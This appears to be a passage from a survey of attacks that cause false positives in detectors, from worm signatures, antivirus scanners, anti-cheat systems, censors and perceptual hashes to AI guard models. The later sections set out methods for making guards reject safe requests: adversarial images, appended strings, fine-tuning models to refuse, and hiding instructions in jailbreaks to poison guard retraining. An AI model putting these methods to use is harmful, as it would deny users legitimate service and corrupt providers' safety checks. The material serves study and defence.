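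A more serious problem is that the corpus contains only past traffic. Many web addresses are easy to predict, because news sites put the date in them and Microsoft numbers its security bulletins. An attacker can send suspicious traffic that contains next week's date. The resulting signature matches nothing in the corpus, so it passes the check, and a week later it blocks news pages with that date in their addresses. Chung and Mok credit the idea to the designers of EarlyBird, another signature generator, who had imagined someone blocking a document before its release. Chung and Mok add that browsers often send a server a date to check whether a page has changed since then. Signatures for the next 30 dates might therefore block every page updated in the coming month.

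A defender could recheck old signatures against new traffic every day. This would probably shorten the damage but not prevent it, because a check can't find the pattern in normal requests until it appears there. The result would also be hard to interpret, because a correct signature could also match nothing for a week and then thousands of requests in an hour when a worm breaks out.

The corpus can also miss rare traffic. Robertson, Maggi and colleagues (2010) found that a few components of web applications receive most of the requests, and the rest receive few. If a password-reset page receives one in every 100,000 requests, a corpus of 100,000 randomly chosen requests has a 37% chance of containing no requests for that page. Yet blocking the page could lock people out of their accounts.

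Even when the corpus does contain the page, the signature may pass, because these systems usually tolerate a few false positives. The false positive rate is an average over all innocent instances, but the attacker cares about only a few of them. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues used a corpus of 100,459 harmless requests to 898 web servers, and allowed some of Polygraph's signatures a false positive rate of up to 1%. Each server accounted for 0.11% of the requests on average, so a signature that blocked every request to one such server would stay far below the limit.

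In 2007, the two researchers who devised the allergy attack presented two more that a corpus cannot stop. They tried them on Polygraph and a similar system, Hamsa, and found the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com. They measured the damage partly with a method based on PageRank, which estimates how often people following links reach each page. Counting blocked pages would have understated the harm, because losing a front page matters more than losing an old article.

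Other checks have weaknesses too. Several networks could compare their candidate signatures and reject any that one of them finds harmful, but an attacker can send the same traffic to all of them. People could approve each signature by hand, but this would be slower, and speed was the reason for automating the work. Chung and Mok expected administrators to switch the system off rather than review signatures themselves.

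### When the aim is a useless signature

An attacker with a real worm can tamper with the same systems so that they produce signatures that miss it. Perdisci and colleagues designed a worm that sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy resembles the worm but lacks the bytes that exploit the vulnerability, so the collector stores both and the system looks for patterns in the mixture.

False positives come in with one of Polygraph's three types of signature, which works much like a spam filter. It gives each string a score,

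λ = ln(share of suspicious traffic with the string / share of innocent traffic with it),

and blocks a request when the scores of its strings add up to more than a threshold. In the test by Perdisci and colleagues, the worm's telltale two bytes occurred in 7 of the 100,459 innocent requests. If they occur in half of the suspicious traffic, their score is about 8.9.

The decoys contained strings that are common in normal traffic, such as "shockwave-flash", which occurred in 11.9% of normal requests. This string contains seven overlapping pieces of nine characters. If each piece occurs in half of the suspicious traffic and 12% of the innocent traffic, it scores only 1.4, but an innocent request with the full string contains all seven and scores 10. That is higher than the score for the worm's own telltale bytes.

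No threshold works well after that. The researchers estimate that a low threshold blocks between 5% and 20% of normal traffic, depending on how common the chosen text is, and that a high one misses nearly every copy of the worm. In their experiments, one decoy per worm was enough to make the signature useless, although Polygraph's designers had reported that the system still worked with 80% noise.

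The false positives are a by-product of this attack, and the defender can avoid them by putting a strict limit on their rate. Polygraph sets its threshold to stay below that limit, so it would let the worm through instead. A saboteur could use the same decoys to get visitors blocked, but only if the defender would rather lose a tenth of the traffic than let the worm through.

Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, showed that a worm can mislead Polygraph without decoys. Each copy of the worm carries a random selection of meaningless extra strings. When Polygraph's samples happen to share some of these strings, it mistakes them for part of the attack and requires them in its signature, which then misses copies that lack them. They estimated that a worm Polygraph could otherwise have stopped after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable machines would infect 33%. These errors are all false negatives,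 and Polygraph makes them even if every sample in its suspicious collection is a worm.

Newsome and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to put traffic into the corpus of innocent samples. A worm author who sends harmless requests containing the bytes that identify the worm, long before releasing it, might cause the corpus check to reject the correct signature. Making the check stricter to stop allergy attacks reduces the number of such requests the worm author needs.

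### Antivirus companies that copy verdicts

Antivirus companies face the same problem with files. Symantec's research laboratory built Hancock, a system that picks byte strings that occur in many variants of a malware family and, according to *Automatic Attack Signature Generation* (2013), are very unlikely to occur in any harmless program. This protects well against accidental matches, but it may protect less well against an attacker who deliberately copies a string from a harmless program into malware, especially if the program is rare or so new that Symantec has no copy.

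The companies also exchange samples, and a company can save work by flagging whatever a respected rival flags. In *Kaspersky Lab accused of sabotaging rivals with fake malware*, Kashyup (2015), an executive of the security company Bromium, said that this exchange depends on trust. Copying also makes agreement between companies misleading. If three companies each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files independently, all three will flag a given harmless file one time in a million, but one time in a hundred if two of them copy the third.

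In 2010, according to Reuters, Kaspersky Lab created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. The files were useless, so no customer lost anything. The experiment demonstrated that companies copied one another's detections, but it doesn't show that anyone was secretly exploiting the copying.

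Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported for Reuters that former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of such attacks and named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They said the attacks had made some of the targets' products delete or disable important files on customers' computers. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. Dark Reading's *Reuters* puts the peak of the alleged attacks between 2009 and 2013.

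Ars Technica's *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors’ products* (2015) says that Kaspersky employees allegedly took rival products apart to learn how they recognised malware, then made junk files that those products could not tell from legitimate ones. This would be an allergy attack on antivirus software, since a rival that wrote a signature for the junk file would also block the legitimate file it resembled. All these articles rest on the same two anonymous sources, so they count as only one piece of evidence.

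Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS", according to Krebs on Security. In a statement on 14 August, the company said that it had never run such a campaign and called such actions "unethical, dishonest and illegal". It also said that it shares its threat data with other vendors, but many companies in the industry do, so this doesn't help to settle the matter. When Reuters asked two weeks later about emails it had obtained, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that they "may not be legitimate" and that the anonymous sources behind them had a hidden agenda.

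Microsoft's investigation and the account from AVG's former technology chief establish that someone was carrying out attacks of this kind. The doctored copy of the printer file fits the alleged method. The dates also fit the alleged campaign, but they would fit anyone active in those years. Kaspersky Lab's responsibility for the attacks remains an allegation, which the company denies.

Copying can also happen without any company deciding to trust a rival. Developers who train malware detectors on VirusTotal's labels pass on any mistakes in those labels to their own products. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* attacks this practice. Requiring several engines to agree won't catch a false verdict that several engines have copied.

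Some scanners look up each file with a remote service, and an attacker may be able to forge the responses. *On The Vulnerability of Anti-Malware Solutions to DNS Attacks* (2021) demonstrates this on Nessus Professional, a security scanner that sends its queries over the Domain Name System (DNS). An attacker positioned between the scanner and the service responded to every query with the code for malware. Nessus then reported every file it scanned as malicious, including parts of the Chrome browser. Forging the opposite response got a known Trojan past a McAfee product. The attacker must be able to intercept the victim's traffic, but doesn't need to craft a file or deceive anyone at the company that runs the service.

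## Harmless data made to match a known bad pattern

An attacker can also cause false positives by copying a pattern that matches one of a detector's existing signatures into a harmless file, message or connection. The attacker must know such a pattern and be able to write it somewhere the detector scans. For a match to affect the harmless data directly, the detector must act on it without human approval. If the detector only raises an alarm, the attacker can still waste the time of whoever has to check it.

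### Finding a pattern and a place to put it

Antivirus vendors keep their signatures secret, but anyone with a copy of the scanner can work them out by trial and error. The attacker takes a file that the scanner flags, changes part of it and scans it again. If the scanner still flags the file, the attacker can ignore that part. Otherwise the attacker splits that part in half and tests each half. For a 20-byte signature in a file of a million bytes, repeated halving takes fewer than 150 scans, while testing every byte separately would take a million.

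Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) automated this search in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*. They ran it on 9,969 malware samples with the open-source scanner ClamAV and four commercial products. On average, 38% of the signatures were byte patterns, which an attacker can copy. Another 54% were checksums of a whole file or a large part of it, which are useless for planting because they match only an exact copy. The method could not recover the remaining 8%.

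Some of the byte patterns had little to do with the malware's harmful behaviour. One contained the Windows product key of a system that researchers use to analyse malware, because several malicious programs check for that key. When Wressnegger and colleagues planted 1,147 recovered patterns in harmless programs, 68% set off the scanner they came from. The share was 95% for ClamAV and 23% for one commercial product, which usually checked whether the surrounding code made sense.

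Planted patterns are mainly useful to outsiders, who can't change a victim's files directly. Many programs copy text from strangers straight into a file, though they restrict which characters it may contain. To see how much these restrictions matter, Wressnegger and colleagues recovered patterns from 200 malicious web scripts:

| Where the attacker writes | Scanner | Patterns with only permitted characters |
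|---|---|---|
| Text of an email | A commercial product | 26 of 27 |
| Name typed at a login prompt | ClamAV | 11 of 35 |
| Name of a browser cookie | Another commercial product | 6 of 31 |

The researchers then attacked server logs, email inboxes and browser cookie files. Servers usually log failed logins along with the name the visitor typed, so an attacker who has been guessing passwords can finish by entering a ClamAV pattern as the name. If the administrator has set ClamAV to delete or quarantine infected files, it removes the log and the evidence of the guessing. The mail program Thunderbird kept many messages in one file, so a single email containing a pattern could make the scanner quarantine or delete the whole inbox. Blank lines in the email could keep the pattern out of the reader's sight. In the cookie attack, a website set a cookie with a pattern as its name, and the scanner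 blocked the browser's entire cookie file. The user then had to log in to other sites again, which gave the attacker a chance to interfere with the login.

Programs can limit the damage by storing each sender's data in a separate file, as Apple Mail did with emails and Microsoft Edge with cookies. This is impractical for a log, which would need a new file for every line. Encrypting stored data would hide the patterns from the scanner, but it would stop other programs from reading the data. Vendors could restrict each signature to the file types where it makes sense, or exempt some files from quarantine. Wressnegger and colleagues think that in the long run scanners will have to check whether a pattern is part of malicious code.

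Antivirus software has flagged a harmless file in this way at least once outside the laboratory. In 2014 the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of payments that many users store on their computers, contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned. Microsoft's antivirus program mistook the file for malware and removed it. Wressnegger and colleagues say it is unclear whether this was a one-off demonstration or part of an automated attack.

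### A user name that deletes a database

Bar and Cohen (2023), two researchers at the security company SafeBreach, extended the attack to databases in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*. They cut a malicious file down to 15 characters that still made Microsoft Defender delete a file's contents, then registered on a test website with those characters as their user name. The website stored the name in its database, and Defender deleted the whole database. The attack worked on several of the most widely used database systems, and the same 15 characters also triggered Kaspersky's product for Linux.

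Some products were much less exposed. Trend Micro's reacted only if the pattern came at the very start of a file, where an outsider can rarely write. The products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne used machine learning and did not react to the planted pattern. Machine-learning detectors can still be vulnerable to induced false positives, since Kozák and Jureček easily got two such detectors to flag harmless programs.

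Microsoft found the problem hard to fix. Its first patch, in April 2023, protected the databases but not web server logs. In August, Bar and Cohen reported that an older MySQL storage format was still vulnerable. Microsoft's second patch, in December, made Defender ignore files laid out like that format. Bar and Cohen got around this patch too, as they describe in *EDR = Erase Data Remotely* (2024), and listed MySQL, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and MongoDB as vulnerable again.

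The second patch also created a way to evade Defender. When Bar and Cohen gave a known malicious script the exempted layout, Defender no longer detected it. An exception meant to prevent false positives had caused a false negative, and the exclusions in SigmaHQ's rules carry the same risk.

Microsoft replied that it had made several improvements and that its approach "strikes a good balance" between risk and functionality. It also noted that customers can choose a mode in which Defender takes no automatic action. Kaspersky said the problem was not a security vulnerability, though it planned improvements. The scanner did behave as designed, but that seems a poor reason to deny a vulnerability when a stranger can erase a customer's database by filling in a form.

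### Chat messages that got players banned

In October 2024 the games company Activision announced that it had disabled a "workaround" in Ricochet, the program that detects cheating in its Call of Duty games. The workaround had affected "a small number of legitimate player accounts", and the company said it had restored all of them. Activision did not explain how the workaround operated.

According to a cheat developer called Zeebler, Ricochet searched the memory of a player's computer for phrases associated with cheating software, such as "Trigger Bot", the name for a program that fires automatically. Zeebler said that anyone in the same game could get a player permanently banned by typing such a phrase in the chat, which put it in the memory of that player's computer. PC Gamer could not verify this, but noted in *Activision says it fixed a 'workaround' in Call of Duty anti-cheat* (2024)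 that it fitted Activision's description.

A hacker known as Vizor, who says he discovered the method, later gave his own account to TechCrunch. According to PC Gamer's *'I had my fun' says hacker*, Vizor first sent one of the phrases to himself and was promptly banned. He then wrote a script that joined a game, posted a message, left and joined another, and he left it running while he was on holiday. When Activision added new phrases to Ricochet's list, he started using those. He claimed to have banned "thousands upon thousands" of players.

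Activision and Vizor may both be telling the truth. Activision regularly bans tens of thousands of accounts at a time, so it might consider a few thousand a small number. But Vizor has an obvious reason to exaggerate, Activision has a reason to play the matter down, and neither has published figures. Some players replied to Activision's announcement by saying they were still locked out, which casts some doubt on its claim that it restored every account, though players banned for cheating might say the same.

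Ricochet permanently banned the streamer BobbyPoff on 3 October. He spent about two weeks appealing and denying accusations of cheating before Activision restored his account. Vizor said he could have continued for years if he had targeted only random players. This is plausible because cheaters also protest their innocence, and an unknown player has no audience to pressure the company.

### Forged requests that make a censor block someone else

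National censors search internet traffic for forbidden content such as the names of banned websites. Many also apply residual censorship: after one forbidden request, they keep blocking traffic between the same two computers for a minute or more, even if it is harmless. An attacker can exploit this by sending a forbidden request with the victim's address forged as the sender. The censor then blocks harmless traffic between the victim and the request's destination, much like the intrusion prevention system that Barreno and colleagues imagined.

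In *Your Censor is My Censor* (2021), Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on the censors of China, Iran and Kazakhstan, using only their own computers as victims. Internet connections normally begin with a handshake in which both sides respond, and an attacker with a forged address never sees the other side's replies. But none of the three censors checked for a complete handshake, and two packets were enough to trigger a block.

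The attacks always succeeded in Iran, and also in Kazakhstan if the forged request used HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol. In China the results ranged from complete success to complete failure, depending on the protocol and the locations of the victim and the server. The attacker's packets have to pass through the same part of the censor's network as the victim's, and the attacker can't tell whether they did.

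Keeping up a block takes little bandwidth. For each connection, the victim's computer picks one of up to 65,535 port numbers, and the Iranian censor blocks only the port number used in the forbidden request. The attacker therefore has to cover all of them before the block expires after 180 seconds, which takes

2 × 65,535 / 180 ≈ 728 packets per second,

or about 0.4 megabits per second. Bock and colleagues calculated this rate but did not test it, because in their experiments the attacker already knew the port. Both Iran and Kazakhstan restart the timer whenever the victim sends another matching packet, so a victim who keeps trying to reconnect prolongs the block.

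In April 2024, China introduced a filter that was even easier to trigger, which blocked connections to certain websites that used QUIC, a newer protocol. A single forged packet could stop a computer from sending data to a given port on a server for three minutes. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues tested the attack on 32 of their own machines outside China in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (2025). For half an hour, each machine sent a request every five seconds to a server in Guangzhou, while an attacking machine sent forged packets that appeared to come from the machine being tested. For 17 of the machines, between 3% and 7% of requests got through. The attack blocked some requests from another seven and had no effect on the remaining eight.

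Zohaib and colleagues warned that someone could use this to cut China off from foreign servers that translate website names into addresses, causing widespread outages. They told the Chinese authorities about the attack in January 2025 and recommended removing the filter. They received no reply, but from 13 March, traffic from outside China no longer triggered the block. It isn't clear whether the warning prompted this change, and the attack still worked from inside the country.

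Censors could make forgery harder by checking for a complete handshake, but the two directions of a connection often take different routes, so one censoring device may see only half of the handshake. Checking is even harder with QUIC, which runs over UDP, a protocol with no handshake of its own. Censors could also stop using residual censorship. Victims can use a proxy, which gives them a different address, or stop sending for a few minutes so that the timer runs out.

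In 2014 China's censor was automatically blocking every address on the public server list of VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship. The developers added innocent addresses to the list, and the censor blocked those too. According to Bock and colleagues, this worked for two days, until the censor began to verify the addresses. The censor could test an address by connecting to it to see whether a VPN server answered, but there is no such simple test for a forged packet.

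### Flooding analysts with alarms

Many intrusion detectors only raise an alarm and leave the response to an analyst. Planting a known attack pattern in harmless traffic then takes up the analyst's time without blocking anyone. In 2001, the tools Stick and Snot automated this by generating packets from the rules of Snort, an open-source intrusion detector. Because the rules were public, attackers did not need to find the patterns by trial and error.

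These packets don't have to be part of a working attack, so the attacker can forge the sender's address and send them quickly. At 100 packets a second, an attacker could trigger 360,000 alarms in an hour. An analyst could dismiss identical alarms together, but alarms from packets generated from hundreds of different rules are harder to group.

A detector that tracks connections can ignore packets that don't belong to one, so the attacker has to open real connections, which is slower and requires a genuine address. This defense works better for an intrusion detector than for a national censor, because a company can usually place its detector where it receives both directions of the company's traffic. The defense doesn't help with protocols that have no handshake.

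The US research organisation MITRE lists this kind of attack as *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry describes attackers who send data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time correcting them. It also covers attackers who make AI agents produce many minor events or actions that need human approval. Even if every request is genuine, a person who has to check hundreds of them could easily start approving them without reading.

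A separate MITRE entry, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, covers attacks meant to gradually undermine confidence in a system, so that the victim spends time and money repairing it and doing its work by hand.

### Different images with the same hash

An ordinary checksum changes completely if someone alters a single pixel of an image. A perceptual hash is a short code designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes or compresses the image. Online services use such codes to recognise copies of known illegal pictures. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes Apple's version, NeuralHash, which works in two steps:

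1. A neural network turns the image into a list of numbers. Its training rewards it for giving similar lists to altered copies of the same image and different lists to different images.
2. A second step treats the list as a point in space and cuts the space with a set of planes. Each plane provides one bit of the hash, which is 1 if the point lies on one side and 0 if it lies on the other.

Suppose the network produces only two numbers, a and b, and the hash has three bits. The first bit is 1 if a > 0, the second if b > 0, and the third if a > b.

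| Image | a | b | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known illegal image | 3 | 1 | 111 |
| Compressed copy of it | 2.8 | 1.1 | 111 |
| Harmless image | −1 | 2 | 010 |
| Harmless image after small changes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 111 |

The altered harmless image matches the illegal one although their numbers are quite different. The attacker only had to move the harmless image's point 2.2 to put it on the same side of each line as the illegal image's point. Copying the illegal image's numbers would have meant moving it 4.1.

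Real hashes are much longer. A 96-bit hash has about 8 × 10^28 possible values, so an attacker could not find a match by trying random pictures. But someone with a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects each bit and adjust the pixels until all the bits match. Attackers can use the same kind of calculation to make guard models reject harmless images.

Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would hash photos before uploading them to iCloud and compare the hashes with those of known child sexual abuse images. The neural network that computes the hashes was already on the phones, and within weeks programmers had extracted it and published pairs of unrelated images with the same hash. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* then studied such attacks systematically and warned that they could be used to frame innocent people.

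Apple replied that a match alone would not get anyone reported. Its servers would examine an account only after a set number of matches, then check the matching pictures with a second hash that Apple kept private. Human reviewers would look at any pictures that matched on both hashes.

The second hash would have been a serious obstacle, because an attacker without a copy of it can't calculate which pixels to change. If one colliding picture in a million also matched the second hash, and Apple required 30 matches, the attacker would need to get about 30 million pictures into the victim's photo library. The real chance could be higher, since both hashes depend on an image's visual content and may produce some of the same false matches. The attacker would also need the hashes of listed images, and the most direct way to obtain such a hash is to possess an illegal picture.

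Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so these safeguards were never tested against a real attacker. Many critics worried less about collisions than about governments demanding searches for other kinds of pictures.

### When a person checks the match

The cases differ mainly in whether anyone looks at a match before somebody suffers for it:

| Case | What happens automatically | When a person looks at it |
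|---|---|---|
| Planted patterns in logs and databases | The scanner deletes or quarantines the file | Afterwards, unless the customer has turned off automatic action |
| Call of Duty | The player receives a permanent ban | Afterwards, if the player appeals |
| National censors | The censor blocks the connection for up to a few minutes | Probably never |
| Alarm flooding | The detector raises an alarm | Before any action |
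| Apple's plan | The servers count matches and apply a second hash | Before any report |

A review helps only if the reviewer can see something that the detector missed. A reviewer who opened the flagged database would find one strange user name among thousands of ordinary ones, and a reviewer who looked at a dog photo whose hash matched that of an illegal image would see that the photo was harmless. A legal pornographic picture with the same hash as an illegal one would be harder to clear. In the Call of Duty case, a reviewer who was told only that a forbidden phrase had appeared in the memory of a player's computer could not have known who put it there unless Activision had kept the chat log and compared it with the flagged phrase. A forged packet gives a reviewer even less evidence, because it carries the victim's address.

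Reviewing every match also takes time, and cheaters would keep playing in the meantime. The delay is more dangerous with malware, since a real infection can spread before anyone reviews the file. This is a good reason for Microsoft to keep automatic action as the default on ordinary computers, where few owners would know how to judge a warning.

Scanners could avoid much of the harm by making their automatic actions easy to undo. Quarantining a file stops most malware about as well as deleting it does, and the owner can get the file back. Quarantining would not be enough for a busy database, because a website that depends on it stops working as soon as the file disappears. The scanner could more safely leave such files in place and alert the administrator, although an attacker could then use the same user name to flood the administrator with alarms.

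## AI guard models made to reject safe requests

Many services that offer an AI model check each request with a second model, called a guard model, before the first one answers. The guard labels the request safe or unsafe, and often gives a category such as violent crime. If it labels the request unsafe, the user gets an error message or a standard refusal. A false positive is a harmless request that the guard labels unsafe.

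Guard models reject some safe requests even when nobody attacks them. In tests reported in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a paper on screening encrypted requests, Meta's Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. An attacker tries to raise this rate, either for everyone or for a chosen user, picture or topic.

The main model can also refuse a request by itself, because it is trained to decline some. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that a guard can cut off a model that would have handled the request well. Users often can't tell whether the guard or the model refused them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the operator can tell, because the guard replaces the model's answer with a fixed text.

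Some attacks make a guard slow and expensive to run without causing it to misclassify anything. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that made guards write 13 to 63 times as much text as usual before reaching a verdict.

### Altered images

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin et al., 2026) describes an attacker who posts pictures of landscapes, pets and household objects on image-sharing sites. Each picture contains small changes that people are unlikely to notice. When someone downloads one, uploads it to an AI service and asks it to remove the background, the service's guard model rejects the request, without the attacker ever having to contact the service.

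The attacker needs a copy of the guard model to calculate how each pixel affects its output, as in the attacks on perceptual hashes. But the guard model classifies the picture and the user's prompt together, and the attacker can't know what the user will type.

One way around this is to write some sample prompts and adjust the picture until the guard rejects it with all of them. An earlier method of this kind was tested against Llama Guard 3 Vision, the version that reads images. It succeeded in 96.5% of cases with its own sample prompts, but in only 68.7% with realistic prompts that had not been used to adjust the picture.

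An attacker can also ignore the prompt and alter a harmless picture so that the guard's internal representation of it resembles that of an unsafe one. This can work because guards tend to reject a clearly unsafe picture whatever the prompt. But if the attacker imitates a single picture, the result may copy its colours and textures instead of whatever made it unsafe. Two methods that did this succeeded in about 59% and 62% of cases.

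Shi and colleagues imitate many unsafe pictures at once. The guard turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the lists for unsafe pictures tend to lie in the same region. Their method moves the harmless picture towards that region by increasing

log[ (1/N) Σ exp(s_j / τ) ],

where N is the number of unsafe pictures, s_j is the similarity between the altered picture and unsafe picture j, and τ controls how much the most similar ones dominate. Suppose the similarities to two unsafe pictures are 0.5 and 0.3. If τ is 0.1, the first counts about seven times as much as the second. The altered picture therefore moves mainly towards the unsafe pictures that are easiest to reach, without having to copy any of them. The method also checks against a few sample prompts that the guard's verdict really changes.

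Using more unsafe pictures raised the attack's success rate from 38% with one picture to 82% with 50 and 85% with 100. Using more than ten sample prompts hardly helped. The attack also worked on at least 75% of pictures submitted without any prompt, so most of its effect comes from the picture.

The main experiment tested four guard models on 100 images from each of two collections of everyday photographs, TextVQA and VQAv2. For each image, a language model wrote ten requests that a real user might make. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

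| Guard model | Sample prompts, TextVQA | Realistic prompts, TextVQA | Realistic prompts, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.9% | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 98.2% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 97.1% | 85.9% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 95.3% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

Without the changes, the guards rejected at most 0.4% of the requests. Shi and colleagues kept this rate low by using only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision had accepted and by replacing any prompt that led to a rejection of the original picture. The rate therefore doesn't measure how often these guards reject ordinary requests.

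Compressing the pictures offered little protection. In a test with a limit of 8 steps instead of 16, saving them as JPEG files lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%. Averaging neighbouring pixels worked best, but the attack still succeeded 61.4% of the time.

Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, citing sample pictures and an automatic measure of visual difference on which identical pictures score 0. The altered pictures scored 0.21 with the smaller limit and 0.31 with the larger one. Someone who compared both versions closely might notice a difference, but a person who downloads the altered picture has probably never seen the original.

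### Rival providers and false accusations

Only 0.7% to 3.7% of the pictures made for one guard also fooled another, probably because the guards process images differently. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service. A user who tries the same picture on both services would see the targeted service reject it and the attacker's accept it.

But low transfer also limits the attack. The saboteur has to know which guard the competitor uses and have full access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This is realistic for the four guards in the experiment, whose weights anyone can download, but not for a guard that a company built and keeps private. Someone who wanted to discredit AI guards in general would need different pictures for each one.

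The attacker also can't control who uses the pictures. If one in every 10,000 pictures uploaded to a service were altered and the guard rejected 80% of those, its false positive rate would rise by 0.008 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice. The attack seems more useful against a narrow target, such as a company's product photographs, which the same customers may upload repeatedly.

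The attacker can also choose which category of violation the guard reports, by imitating unsafe pictures from only that category. Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of harmless pictures as violent crime in one test and 79.8% as sex-related crime in another. The rates for LLaVA-Guard were slightly lower, at 76.7% for violence and 77.3% for sexual content.

The category makes little difference to the user if the service only refuses the request. But if the service counts violations and suspends accounts, someone could lose their account over a holiday photograph. As with Apple's plan to scan photos, the outcome then depends largely on whether a person looks at the picture before the service acts. A reviewer would easily see the mistake, because the picture still looks harmless.

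### Text added to every request

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, had already carried out a similar attack with text when Shi and colleagues described attacks that induce false positives in these guards as unexplored. Many programs insert what the user types into a stored prompt template before sending it to an AI service. An attacker might use a security flaw in the program to add a short piece of text to the template, or trick the user into installing a template that already contains it. The guard then rejects nearly everything the user asks.

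The search for this text begins with an openly harmful request, which the guard would reject. A program then replaces and deletes parts of it, keeping versions that still make the guard reject harmless prompts. It favours versions that are short and unlike the original. The result is often a meaningless string that contains no harmful request.

The table shows how many harmless requests the guard models rejected when the attacker had full access to the models, with the average length of the added text in brackets.

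| Guard model | Text at the end of the request | Text at a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% (42 characters) | 53.5% (52 characters) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% (35 characters) | 79.6% (56 characters) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% (40 characters) | 83.5% (37 characters) |

When the attacker could use only English words, 30 characters of text were enough to block 97.4% of requests to Llama Guard 3. The text worked best on short requests.

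The newer guards were easier to attack. The average success rate across the experiment's seven settings rose from 76% against the first Llama Guard to 93% against the third. Zhang, Xiong and Mao conclude that developers have paid too little attention to false positives. Another possible explanation is that the newer guards are better at spotting a harmful fragment in a long text, which would also make them react more strongly to a planted one.

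The attack is harder without access to the guard's weights. An attacker who could only submit requests and read the replies still blocked 85% of requests to Llama Guard 3 with about 12 characters of attack text. The same approach made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 refuse 53% of requests and GPT-4o refuse 16%. Attack text found using Llama Guard 3 also blocked 66% of requests to Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% of requests to GPT-4o.

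Zhang, Xiong and Mao also poisoned the main model. After they further trained GPT-3.5 on ten harmless requests paired with refusals, it refused 57% of harmless requests. In another version, they used 20 examples to train it to refuse requests containing a certain ordinary sentence, and it refused 78% of harmless requests that contained the sentence. GPT-4o refused only 2% and 13% in the same two tests. They suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attacks because it reasons better, but the experiments don't rule out other differences between the models.

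An attacker who can rewrite a template could also delete it or fill it with openly harmful text, but a short, meaningless string takes longer to find. The error message also delays discovery, because users who read that their request broke the rules are likely to blame their own wording first.

### Poisoned updates

Changing a template affects only the people who use it, while changing the guard affects everyone whose requests it screens. *Rapid Poison* attacks a method called Rapid Response, which keeps guards up to date with new jailbreaks, prompts written to get forbidden answers from a model:

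1. The provider collects jailbreaks that got past the guard.
2. A language model writes several variants of each one.
3. The provider retrains the guard on these variants, labelled unsafe, and on ordinary conversations, labelled safe.

The attacker submits a working jailbreak that also contains hidden instructions for the model that writes the variants. The jailbreak behaves like any other when the provider tests it. But when the model is asked to write variants, it follows the hidden instructions and writes harmless text of a kind the attacker has chosen. The guard then learns to treat this kind of text as unsafe.

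As in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the attacker does not alter the labels. But here the "unsafe" label is wrong, and the system applies it automatically because the text came from a jailbreak.

The training set in the experiments had 6,000 samples, half of them variants of jailbreaks. Each jailbreak had about three variants, so 18 doctored jailbreaks were enough to poison up to 1% of the set. The table shows how the retrained guard, based on Llama Guard 4, handled harmless requests.

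| What the attacker chose | Rejected requests of that kind | Rejected requests of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0–23%, depending on the format |
| Questions in HTML, the format of web pages | 100% | Under 0.3% |
| One of five school or university subjects | 47–98%, average 78% | 4.7% on average |
| Requests that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of those that mention Claude |

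A guard retrained without poisoned data rejected almost none of the questions in any format. Law questions were the easiest to block, and high school biology questions were the hardest.

In the attack on the name ChatGPT, the harmless texts labelled unsafe came from the same collection of conversations as the training samples labelled safe. The two groups differed mainly in that name, so the guard learned to use it as a shortcut for identifying unsafe requests. When the attacker took the harmless texts from elsewhere, the guard also rejected more requests that mentioned Claude, 48% instead of 19%.

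The attack can also make the guard reject ordinary requests of all kinds, though less reliably. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the guard rejected up to 88% of them. In a comparison across four collections of such requests, it rejected 39% to 50% with 5% of the training set poisoned and 0.8% to 3.2% with none poisoned. A provider would probably notice this before releasing the guard, but *Rapid Poison* argues that the attacker could still benefit, because the provider might loosen the guard in response, which would let more jailbreaks through.

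A narrow attack is much harder to notice. If one request in 1,000 is a question in HTML, blocking all such questions adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the guard's overall false positive rate. The attacker could be a company that wants an AI service to stop answering questions about a competitor.

The attack works only if the model that writes the variants obeys the hidden instructions. In *Rapid Poison*, the share of law questions rejected fell from 98% to 0% when the researchers used a model trained to ignore such instructions. They also tried screening each jailbreak first with a detector, which missed about 10% of the doctored ones. An attacker would then have to submit around 175 doctored jailbreaks to get 18 through. The researchers expect attackers who adapt their instructions to do better.

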